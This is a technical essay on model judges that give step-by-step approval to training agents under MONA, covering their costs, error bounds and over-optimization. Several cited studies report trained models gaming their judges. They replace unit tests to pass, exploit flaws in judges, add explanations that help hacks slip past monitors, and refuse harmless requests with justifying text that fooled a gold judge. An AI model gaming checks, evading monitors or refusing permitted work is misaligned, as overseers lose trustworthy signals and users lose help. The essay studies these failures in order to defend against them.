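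Making each step larger, as MONA allows, also leaves fewer judgments to pay for.

### Costs outside the bill

Checking a judge's accuracy takes human labor. Wang and colleagues paid at most $249.60 for a judge to label all 305 tasks, but they could measure its accuracy only because people had spent over 5,000 hours labeling the same steps. They also went through dozens of versions of the judging prompt. *Judging the Judges* (2024), which tested judges on finished answers, used about $125 of OpenAI credits, 200 hours of GPU time and 75 hours of human annotation.

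One check isn't enough, because labels from sampled continuations depend heavily on the policy that produced the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this problem for reasoning steps. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a common compromise for conversational agents, in which automated judges run continuously and people periodically audit samples.

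When a judge is very cheap to run, most of the cost comes from having people audit it. If people check 400 steps at each of five points during the ALFWorld run, the steps come from different attempts, and the judge agrees with them on 80% of the steps, each check measures the agreement rate with a standard error of two percentage points. At 30 seconds per step, the five checks would take 17 hours and cost $250, about eight times JEV's bill. At the pace of the OSWorld-Pro annotators, they would take about 600 hours and cost $8,900.

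Longer reasoning raises the cost only moderately when a single request covers a whole trajectory. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $188.99 with no reasoning and $249.60 at the maximum setting, an increase of only 32% because most of the tokens were input. The increase would be much larger if the judge reasoned separately about every step, as in the earlier estimates for the ALFWorld run.

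When the models judged whether a step had made progress, the extra reasoning raised Sol's score by 5.2 points and the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra's by 1.6, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.8. All three did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Using several judges, an alternative to longer reasoning, costs at least two to three times as much as using a single judge, according to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025).

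### Replacing a person's foresight

A model can score 576,000 actions for $30, while people would cost $72,000, which nobody will pay. The case for replacing people with models rests on this difference, but it also assumes that a model's predictions are about as accurate as a person's on the same steps, since otherwise the two prices are not comparable.

Wang and colleagues compare how people and models judge agent steps, but they do not test foresight. The table shows how well a second person and GPT-5.6 Sol matched the human labels. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

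| Question about the step | Second person | Sol, no reasoning | Sol, maximum reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 67.8 | 94.3 |

With maximum reasoning, Sol can nearly replace a person for recording what an agent has completed. It falls far short of a person on progress, which a developer needs to credit steps, and further short on feasibility. Feasibility is the closest of the four to a forecast because it concerns whether the agent could still complete the subgoal by acting appropriately. People judged the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of steps and Sol at 5.1%, so Sol was again too optimistic.

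Some of this gap may come from the instructions. The annotators had detailed guidelines, including one that checking finished work usually doesn't count as progress. The judge's prompt called for a yes or no answer but didn't define progress or feasibility. Adding those definitions to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

Both the annotators and the model could see the whole trajectory, so these results don't show how well either would forecast. It is unclear whether anyone has published a direct comparison. Such a comparison would show people and a model the same histories, ask each for the agent's chance of success after the next step, and check the answers against repeated continuations. Running 20 continuations for each of 200 steps would make 4,000, about a fifth of the number of attempts in one of Liu and colleagues' training runs. Three people spending two minutes each on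 every step would need 20 hours in total. People might also forecast badly, since agreeing about a trajectory after reading all of it is much easier than predicting how it will go.

When the realistic alternative is training on outcomes alone, a model judge can be worth $30 even if it judges less well than a person. But under MONA the agent has no other source of foresight, so a low price doesn't make up for a judge that reliably approves the wrong step.

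The savings can pay for some human judgment. Having people score 1% of the 576,000 actions would take 48 hours at 30 seconds each and cost $720. It seems sensible to choose some at random as well as those the judge is unsure about. JEV gave the cold mug 0.79, which doesn't look like an unsure score, so checking only the unsure cases would probably miss it.

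## How judge errors limit what the agent can learn

If a judge's scores were exactly right, an agent trained on approval alone could learn to do a task perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for MONA, along with a weaker guarantee for scores based on an imperfect expert. Real judges make mistakes, and how much these limit what the agent learns depends mostly on whether the errors differ between the actions the agent is choosing from.

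### Exact approval

An optimal policy, written π*, gets the highest possible expected reward from every situation. Suppose the approval for an action equals the value, under π*, of the situation that follows. The MONA agent then picks the action a that maximizes

r_I(s_i, a) + expected v_π*(s_{i+1})

This sum is Q*(s_i, a), the action value under the optimal policy. The agent therefore takes an optimal action in every situation, although training never credits an action with a later reward.

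In the second theorem, the approval comes from the values of an expert who may be far from optimal. The trained agent then does at least as well as the expert from every situation s:

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s)

At each step, the agent takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. That action is at least as good as the expert's, and the same is true at the next step.

The improvement can be large. Suppose a task has three critical steps, any mistake causes failure, and the expert gets each step right half the time. The expert succeeds in 12.5% of attempts. The right first action has a value of only 0.25, because the expert would still have to get two more steps right, but the wrong one has a value of 0. An agent that always takes the action with the higher value gets all three steps right and succeeds every time.

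Both theorems assume that training always finds the highest-scoring action, and both concern the measured reward. If the reward depends on a thermometer, the optimal policy may include dipping the thermometer in coffee, and approval based on that policy would teach the agent to do the same. For their gridworld experiments, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a policy that solved the task as intended.

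### A bound on the loss

A short standard argument extends the first theorem to judges that make errors. Suppose every estimate Q̂ is within e of the true Q*. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest estimate. Then

Q*(s, a*) ≤ Q̂(s, a*) + e ≤ Q̂(s, â) + e ≤ Q*(s, â) + 2e

so choosing â loses at most 2e. Over T steps, the losses add up to at most 2eT.

In an episode of 30 steps, an error of e = 0.005 lowers the success rate by at most 2 × 0.005 × 30 = 0.30, so an agent that could have succeeded 95% of the time would still succeed at least 65% of the time. With e = 0.02, the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because a success rate can't fall by more than 1. The forecasts of coding agents' success described earlier were often off by several tenths.

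The agent's loss can reach the bound. For example, at each of 30 steps, the agent could have a careful option and a slightly careless one that lowers the final chance of success by 0.01. A judge with errors of 0.005 might score the two equally, and an agent that always took the careless option would lose the full 0.30.

In most tasks, the loss is smaller. A judge can rank the wrong action first only if that action's value is within 2e of the best one's. If just 5 of the 30 steps have such close alternatives, the bound for e = 0.02 falls from 1.2 to 0.20. Reaching the bound also requires the judge to overrate the worse action by e and underrate the better one by e, whereas a generally optimistic judge overrates both.

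The bound depends on the judge's largest error, so a small average error doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well. A judge could be exactly right at 29 steps and rank the actions in reverse order at the one step that decides the task. The agent would then fail every time, even though the judge's average error would be small.

Similarly, for the second theorem, if the estimates are within e of the expert's action values, the agent ends up at most 2eT worse than the expert. The value question is about the agent in training, so here the agent's current policy replaces the expert, and the bound limits how much worse the next policy can be than the current one.

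### Random errors

Suppose a judge says yes or no to each step, and random errors flip a share f of its verdicts. A good step then gets a yes with probability 1 − f and a bad step with probability f. The expected difference between them shrinks from 1 to

(1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

If the judge flips 40% of its verdicts, the difference is 0.2. Good steps still score higher on average, but it takes more verdicts to see it. For the average scores of a good and a bad step to differ by two standard errors, each step needs about

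n = 8f(1 − f) / (1 − 2f)²

verdicts, which is 6 for f = 0.25 and 48 for f = 0.4.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for finished answers to mathematics and coding problems. They use a more general factor,

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which equals 1 − 2f when both rates are f. In theory, the model learns in the right direction if J is above 0, learns nothing if J is 0, and learns the wrong thing if J is negative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at 0. Its summary of the case above 0 is "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors mainly change how fast the model learns.

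Some models learn well despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In one set of results that Gupta and Joshi review, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 4.8% to 72.0%, even though the researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Without flips, it reached 75.9%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports peak scores on unit tests of 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.851 at 40%, and 0.781 at 50%, where the verdicts contain no information about correctness. If the model would reach roughly 0.781 without useful verdicts, then with both error rates at 40% (J = 0.2) it kept about 60% of the gain it made at 5%. These figures come from a single random seed.

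However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though J was still 0.4. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. In one comparison at J = 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

An error is "random" here if it depends only on whether the step is good. JEV gave almost the same labels when asked twice, so repeating the question won't expose its errors. Those errors could still be random across different steps, and if they are, an agent that meets many similar situations can average them out.

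### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

As the section on calibration explained, an error b(s) that is the same for every action in a situation cancels when training compares those actions:

argmax_a [Q(s, a) + b(s)] = argmax_a Q(s, a)

An error that depends on the action changes what the agent learns. In the mug example, heading for the microwave has a value of 0.6 and putting the cold mug down has a value of 0.4. If the judge overrates the second action by 0.3 and gets the first one right, it scores them 0.6 and 0.7. The order reverses whenever the errors favor the worse action by more than the difference in value. More training then makes the agent more likely to put the cold mug down.

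A judge's error can be unrelated to the task. In one experiment in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, the model that gave feedback was biased toward its own format for tool calls, and its feedback suppressed the tags that the agent was supposed to put around its actions.

Judges can also consistently reject good work. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% were correct, and repairing such errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5. In another case, a language-model judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter, which discourages correct answers most on the problems where a model has most to learn. Adding judges helps only a little, because the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that the nine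 were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. The next section covers the worst cases, in which the agent can produce the feature that misleads the judge.

### Noisy approval in a gridworld

MONA tests approval that contains errors in Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends if a box goes into the hole in view of a camera, so the intended behavior is to deliver one box. The hack is to block the camera's view with a box and then deliver both.

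Farquhar and colleagues defined the approval as the value of each situation under a policy that behaves as intended, plus random noise. Without noise, the myopic agent did the task properly and never learned the hack. As the noise grew, it did the task less consistently. Even with a lot of noise, they could restore good performance by letting the agent optimize over more steps, and it still didn't hack.

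Noise probably hurts here because nearby situations have similar values. A situation k steps from delivering a box is worth about 1 − 0.01k, so a step in the right direction leads to a value only 0.02 higher than a step in the wrong one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it reverses this order about 44% of the time. But it would almost never hide a push that leaves both boxes stuck, because that lowers the value by about 1. Looking a few steps further ahead lets the agent count the real reward for a delivery, which is large compared with the noise.

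When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.9, the disastrous push would look better than a good step about 22% of the time. At this noise level, MONA was worse at avoiding the hack than with no approval. Random approval can evidently lead an agent into a hack by accident, though training gives it no reason to plan one.

The researchers seem to have drawn the noise once for each situation. The agent in these tests computed its policy from a table of values, so it couldn't average the errors over similar situations as a language model might. A real judge's errors would also follow patterns, such as a preference for visible progress, which these tests didn't cover.

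### Learned approval in the same gridworld

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a pilot study from March 2026, Nathan Heath replaced exact approval with approval learned from data. He trained two simple classifiers on steps from sampled attempts. One predicts the probability of intended behavior, and the other predicts the probability of hacking. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

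| Training signal | Intended behavior, % | Hacking, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 91.5 |
| MONA, exact approval | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| MONA, best learned approval | 11.9 | 0.0 |

The first two rows come from results the MONA team had released from runs of about a million steps. The learned-approval run had 1,536 steps, which could be as few as 31 episodes, since each episode can last up to 50 steps. Most of Heath's configurations also used a single random seed.

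The short training could explain the gap in the last row just as well as the imperfect judge could. It could also explain the absence of hacking, as Heath points out, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Running exact approval for the same 1,536 steps would show how much of the gap is due to the judge.

Even if a longer run succeeded, it would still be unclear how to train the second classifier to predict the hacks MONA is meant to prevent. The classifier needs examples that someone has labeled as hacking, and nobody can label hacks they can't recognize.

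### Why the more accurate judge can teach more slowly

Accuracy measures how often a judge ranks two options correctly, but an agent learns from the differences between scores. Suppose one judge always gives the right action 0.51 and the wrong one 0.50. Another gives them 0.9 and 0.1 but reverses them at random 20% of the time. The first judge is perfectly accurate and provides an average difference of 0.01. The second provides

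0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48

and would teach much faster at the same learning rate.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect for finished answers. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers a particular policy tends to give. They prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

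variance^(−1/3)

however accurate the scores are. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises the minimum time tenfold.

To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on different reward models, treating a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. The table shows four of the seven rewards they compared. They first put all the rewards on the same scale, because multiplying scores would also increase their variance.

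| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0 |
| Reward model trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100 |

Training on the compressed true reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), a learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. Across the six rewards other than the true one, true improvement after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the six rewards include the compressed one. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation,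 at 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and could then fall. In a separate test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate to produce a larger gain in true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the language model.

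The same reasoning helps explain the difference between the value and progress questions in hindsight. Liu and colleagues weighted the judge's scores by 0.5, so the average gap of 0.05 between useful and useless actions on the value question adds only 0.025 to the difference in advantage, while the gap of 0.36 on the progress question adds 0.18.

An agent could learn slowly even from a perfectly calibrated foresight judge, because most steps in a long task barely change the chance of success. When there is no immediate reward, a developer can multiply all approval scores by ten without changing which action scores highest. This speeds up learning but also makes the judge's random errors ten times larger.

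The distinctions a judge needs to make between actions also change during training. Once an agent always heats the mug first, rewarding that step no longer helps it improve. Further improvement depends on finer choices, which the same judge may score almost equally.

### Can the agent surpass its judge?

Liu and colleagues' agent outperformed a judge that acted poorly, but it also learned from outcomes. The evidence from *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* has a similar limitation. Its agent completed 31–34% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, while the teacher model acting alone completed 26.4%. But the teacher's judgments could only strengthen or weaken the credit that training had already given a step, and the agent performed about as well as a comparison policy trained by a standard method.

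The example of the three critical steps shows that an agent trained on approval alone can far surpass the expert whose values it learns from. But a judge that knew those values could do equally well by always taking the action it scored highest. A perfectly trained MONA agent simply takes the action with the highest combined judge's score and immediate reward. Why train an agent instead of letting the judge choose the actions?

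An agent that writes code, unlike one in ALFWorld, has no list of actions to choose from. If the agent proposes a good action 1% of the time, that action appears among eight proposals only 7.7% of the time, and the judge can't choose it otherwise. Training can make the agent propose it more often.

Training can also average out a judge's random errors, because the agent may learn the rule that fits most situations and apply it in the rest.

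Cost is another consideration. A developer can let the judge reason at length during training and then run the agent without it.

The MONA experiments with language models are only weak evidence that this works. The agents outperformed the frozen copies of themselves that judged them, but they also earned immediate rewards, and in the coding experiment only the agent had instructions to do badly. A cleaner test would train an agent on a judge's approval alone and compare it with the same judge choosing from the agent's proposals.

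In principle, the agent could keep improving if the judge estimated the values of the new policy each time the agent had learned from the values of the old one, because the second theorem would then apply again. With exact values, repeating this leads to an optimal policy in a finite task. But the judge would have to know how good the agent has become, and it may not be able to tell from the history of one attempt.

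Judging can also get harder as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If the same happens with judges of agent steps, J shrinks during training, and the agent may stop improving well before the judge's J on a weaker agent would suggest.

### Good moves the judge doesn't recognize

Suppose an unusual action leads to success 90% of the time, but the judge expects only 30%. The usual action succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge scores it correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually favor the unusual action, because its successes add to the credit for that step. Under MONA, the unusual action gets a reward of 0.3 however often it succeeds, so training makes it rarer. The agent's success rate ends up 30 percentage points lower than it could be, and more training doesn't fix this.

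This is also how MONA discourages dipping a thermometer in coffee. The judge can't tell a brilliant action from a hack, because both seem unhelpful and both lead to a high reward. Training can't keep one and discard the other unless other information distinguishes them. Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss of plans like AlphaGo's Move 37 for this reason. In Go, at least, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising win is still genuine.

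If the judge assumes that a less capable overseer will finish the task, the second theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the agent will do as well as that overseer.

A compromise is to let the agent optimize over a few steps. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version in which training credits each step with its own reward, the rewards of the next M steps, and the approval for what comes after. The judge then doesn't have to predict the benefit of an odd first move if that benefit is obvious a few steps later. But training can also reinforce a hack that fits within those steps.

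A longer horizon can lower even the measured reward. The paper includes a small decision problem in which an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91 and one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better after two steps ends badly.

In a version of Camera Dropbox with four partly transparent boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could optimize without learning the hack. In a real task, the developer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to make a cautious guess when setting the horizon.

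## Agents that learn to please the judge

When a judge underrates a good action, the agent loses that action. Overrating a bad action can do more damage, because training then makes the bad action more common.

Suppose an agent takes a certain useless step 1% of the time, and the judge always scores that step 0.9. The judge correctly scores all the agent's other steps 0.5, so it is right about 99% of the untrained agent's steps. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of one action against another by e^(η × difference in scores), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, the odds of the useless step grow by a factor of e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 per update. They start at 1 to 99, are even after 23 updates, and reach 99 to 1 after 46. By then, the judge's accuracy on the agent's steps has fallen from 99% to 1%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

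Researchers use the term over-optimization for cases where the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off or falls. For this to happen, the agent only has to occasionally try a step that the judge overrates. It doesn't need to understand the judge or intend to deceive it.

The training experiments below all scored single answers, not the steps of a longer task.

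### Over-optimization since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the decline develops. A "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and its labels trained the proxy reward models that the researchers then optimized against. One method was best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score followed the curve

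R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy's score is still rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but over a greater distance from the original model. Larger language models gained less from the optimization, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

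Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They too found that performance can level off or fall beyond a certain amount of optimization. Their new scaling law accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

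### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges for up to 1,200 steps. The table compares four of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's α times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

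| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's score of the trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell in the same way |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fell in the same way |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

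The second and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well before training, but training on them had opposite results. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones only raised the peak and delayed the decline. A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline.

The last row looks like a success until one reads the answers. The researchers inspected over 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The model consistently refused harmless requests and added text that made the refusal look justified. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, and several rewrites of its prompt aimed at this very trick didn't help. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. (The other two trained models did less well on that benchmark.)

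The reasoning judge had probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a model that fooled one could also fool the other. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

### Which flaws a model exploits

A judge may have many flaws, and a model won't necessarily exploit the worst one, because it can only learn from answers it actually produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

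exposure = responses per training step × share with the flaw × judge's false-positive rate

Suppose a worthless kind of answer makes up 2% of the 256 responses in each step, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 rewarded responses per step. Another worthless kind makes up 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.2. The model should exploit the first kind first, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

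The researchers tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved math problems. Its only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with a reference. They examined 14 known kinds of worthless answer, such as stray symbols and bare claims to be correct. The model hardly ever produced these by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce each kind at one of three rates and rotated the rates across three starting models. A kind that was common in one run was therefore rare in another run with the same judge. In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, the model learned to exploit the judge.

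The table compares exposure with three simpler predictors. The AUROC here measures how well each one ranks exploited flaws above the rest.

| Predictor, measured before training | First exploited flaw named correctly, of 12 runs | AUROC, four main judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| How often the model produces the flaw | 2 | 0.847 |
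| Judge's overall accuracy | Cannot distinguish flaws | 0.379 |

A judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance. The model exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but it exploited the 93.3% accurate judge from which that one was fine-tuned in only one run. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit first in all six.

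The model exploited judges only on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted response in a group of eight gets the advantage

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of responses the judge accepts. On hard problems q was about 0.2 and the advantage 1.9, and on easy ones q was about 0.64 and the advantage 0.7. A fake success is worth more when real ones are rare, as they are early in training on a long agent task.

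When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block the flaw that had come to dominate a main run, the model's first exploit came only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different flaw. In other runs, a second flaw replaced the first without any intervention, and each time the judge accepted the new flaw more often than the old one.

The study covers only one small model, and the researchers already knew about the flaws and had to plant most of them. Some judges also held up well. One resisted the model throughout training, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 kinds of flaw on at most 1.5% of problems, so training against it seemed pointless.

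If exposure works the same way for agent steps, the biggest danger may be ordinary mistakes, which occur without anyone planting them. In the earlier example, the agent puts down the cold mug half the time, and JEV rated a similar step highly. An error that the agent makes often and the judge fails to recognize has far higher exposure than a strange string of symbols.

### Accuracy before training and hacking afterwards

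A developer can also use a judge as a monitor that penalizes bad behavior while a separate reward scores results. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by training Qwen3-4B to write code. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could also pass by replacing the tests. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in all ten runs. When the monitor, Qwen3-235B, deducted 3 points for each response it flagged, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

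For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the correct labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the model's ability to write correct code at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

Expected rewards show how a monitor with random errors can work. With 90% accuracy, hacking earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

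An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began to spread, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

and honesty pays better. Rewording the hack can't change these figures, because the errors follow no pattern. A real judge's errors do. If the model finds a presentation that gets half its hacks past the judge, hacking earns 3.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.0. Something like this happened in the experiment. Among hacked responses, the share with an explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with one, and explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the hack.

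Part of the gap arises because Qwen3-235B caught fewer hacks. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy catches 90% of hacks. Qwen3-235B had an accuracy of 86% on recorded responses but caught only 67% of the hacks, because the researchers had set its threshold to keep false alarms rare. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy is a fairer comparison because it caught about the same share of hacks as Qwen3-235B. It did no worse despite raising many more false alarms, so the pattern in the errors does seem to matter.

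Accuracy on recorded responses also did not predict well how four real judges would compare in training. GLM 5.1 scored 85.2% and Qwen3-235B 85.7%, but the model trained under GLM solved 19.4% of the problems afterwards, compared with 12.7% under Qwen. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason helped Qwen and hurt GLM. The tricks the model learned also worked on other judges. In the first three runs with Qwen3-235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had not trained against fell by 30% to 34%.

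### The same drift in prompts

Over-optimization can happen without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports on systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt and keeps the version that a judge scores highest. In one case, the rewritten prompt included an instruction to use vocabulary that the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding defects.

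The judge can be over-optimized too. Its developer tuned a prompt for rating code until the ratings exactly matched people's on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, the exact-match rate was 51.9%. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because people labeled only the first 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate their ratings labeled the rest. Still, 15 examples were too few to show that the judge was ready.

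### Why myopic training doesn't help

MONA removes the incentive to set up a reward several steps ahead, but an agent can still learn to please the judge within a single step. Most of the experiments above were also myopic, since each answer was a complete episode, so the problems they found could also occur at each step of a MONA agent's task.

Short commands give an agent fewer ways to mislead the judge, unless the judge also reads the agent's explanations. But many of these judges had a reference answer or a finished text to work from, and a foresight judge has neither. It is also harder to check whether an action only seems promising than whether an answer is false.

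### An objection and a reply

In the comments on the MONA blog post, a reader imagined other models debating and scoring every action of a computer-using agent. He asked whether training would just teach the agent to hack these judges by taking actions that look good but accomplish nothing.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the MONA paper, saw no reason to expect this from an agent as weak as the one described. He agreed that an overseer will sometimes approve a wrong click, such as opening a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page. But he argued that the overseer would then see the menu in the history and approve going back, and shouldn't immediately repeat the mistake. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still able to complete tasks.

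The 2026 results count against the first part of Shah's reply, because they show that weak models can learn to fool judges by trial and error. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and some of the judges they fooled were many times larger. Shah's expectation still fits short training runs with a robust judge, since Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps unless they had planted flaws for the model to exploit.

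Shah's point about recovery is better, but it requires a judge that recognizes the mistake once it is in the history. After the agent had put the cold mug in the cabinet, JEV still gave low foresight scores to taking it out and going to the microwave. Training on those scores would not encourage an agent to recover. Shah was thinking mainly of human overseers, who would probably have noticed the cold mug.

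Another participant argued that with a human involved in the scoring, the agent at least won't learn actions that are obviously bad to people, such as writing gibberish. This seems right, and a fully automated judge lacks that safeguard. He added that an agent can more easily hack a person's approval of the result of a weeks-long project than of a single step, so MONA is still an improvement if people would otherwise judge the result. That second argument doesn't apply where a program can reliably check the result, as in ALFWorld, because MONA then gives up a training signal that the agent can't influence by persuasion.

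On balance, the objection is correct about the incentive, but it is probably too pessimistic to expect every agent to become useless. How bad the outcome is depends on whether the agent already tends to make the same errors as the judge, and on how long training continues.

### Screening, auditing, updating and stopping

Before training, a developer can test the judge on recorded trajectories from the agent itself. The developer needs to know how often the agent takes each kind of bad step and how far the judge overrates it, not just the judge's overall accuracy. Lyu and colleagues measured how often flaws occurred using 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run. If a flaw doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its true rate is very likely below 3/4,000, or 0.075%. Even if the judge always accepted it, its exposure would be at most 256 × 0.00075 ≈ 0.19, a tenth of the lowest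 exposure at which they saw exploitation in the main runs. This estimate applies only to the start of a run, because the agent's behavior changes during training.

People therefore need to check fresh samples throughout training, without seeing the judge's scores. If 5% of the steps that the judge approves are exploits, a random sample of 60 approved steps has a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Checking all 60 takes half an hour at 30 seconds each. The checks should be frequent because new exploits can follow quickly. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 training steps after the first. A second language model is a useful extra check but a poor replacement for people, since tricks learned on one judge often work on others.

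*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* adds an easy check, which is to plant test cases that no honest agent can pass. One case that was impossible by accident exposed agents that had found the answer key. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract tasks, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to the key. To check a judge that estimates the long-term value of each step, a developer could include tasks that are impossible to complete. Every step in these tasks has a value of 0, so a rising average score would show that the agent is learning to please the judge.

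When an audit finds an exploit, the developer can add the examples to the judge's training data or prompt. The blocked-flaw runs suggest that a single patch helps only briefly, so the developer has to update the judge regularly and cover the agent's current behavior. The developer also has to test each new version on cases that weren't used to tune it. Under MONA, the labels should come from people who judge each step without seeing its outcome.

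Changes to the rest of the training setup can also help. In a medical chat task where the model learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, Wong and colleagues lowered the monitor's threshold, replaced hard problems with easier ones and used a more capable judge. Wrongful agreement fell by 23.2 percentage points, with no loss of performance. Increasing the penalty is riskier. In one coding setup with a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, doubling the penalty led 40% of runs to collapse into worthless answers that the monitor didn't flag.

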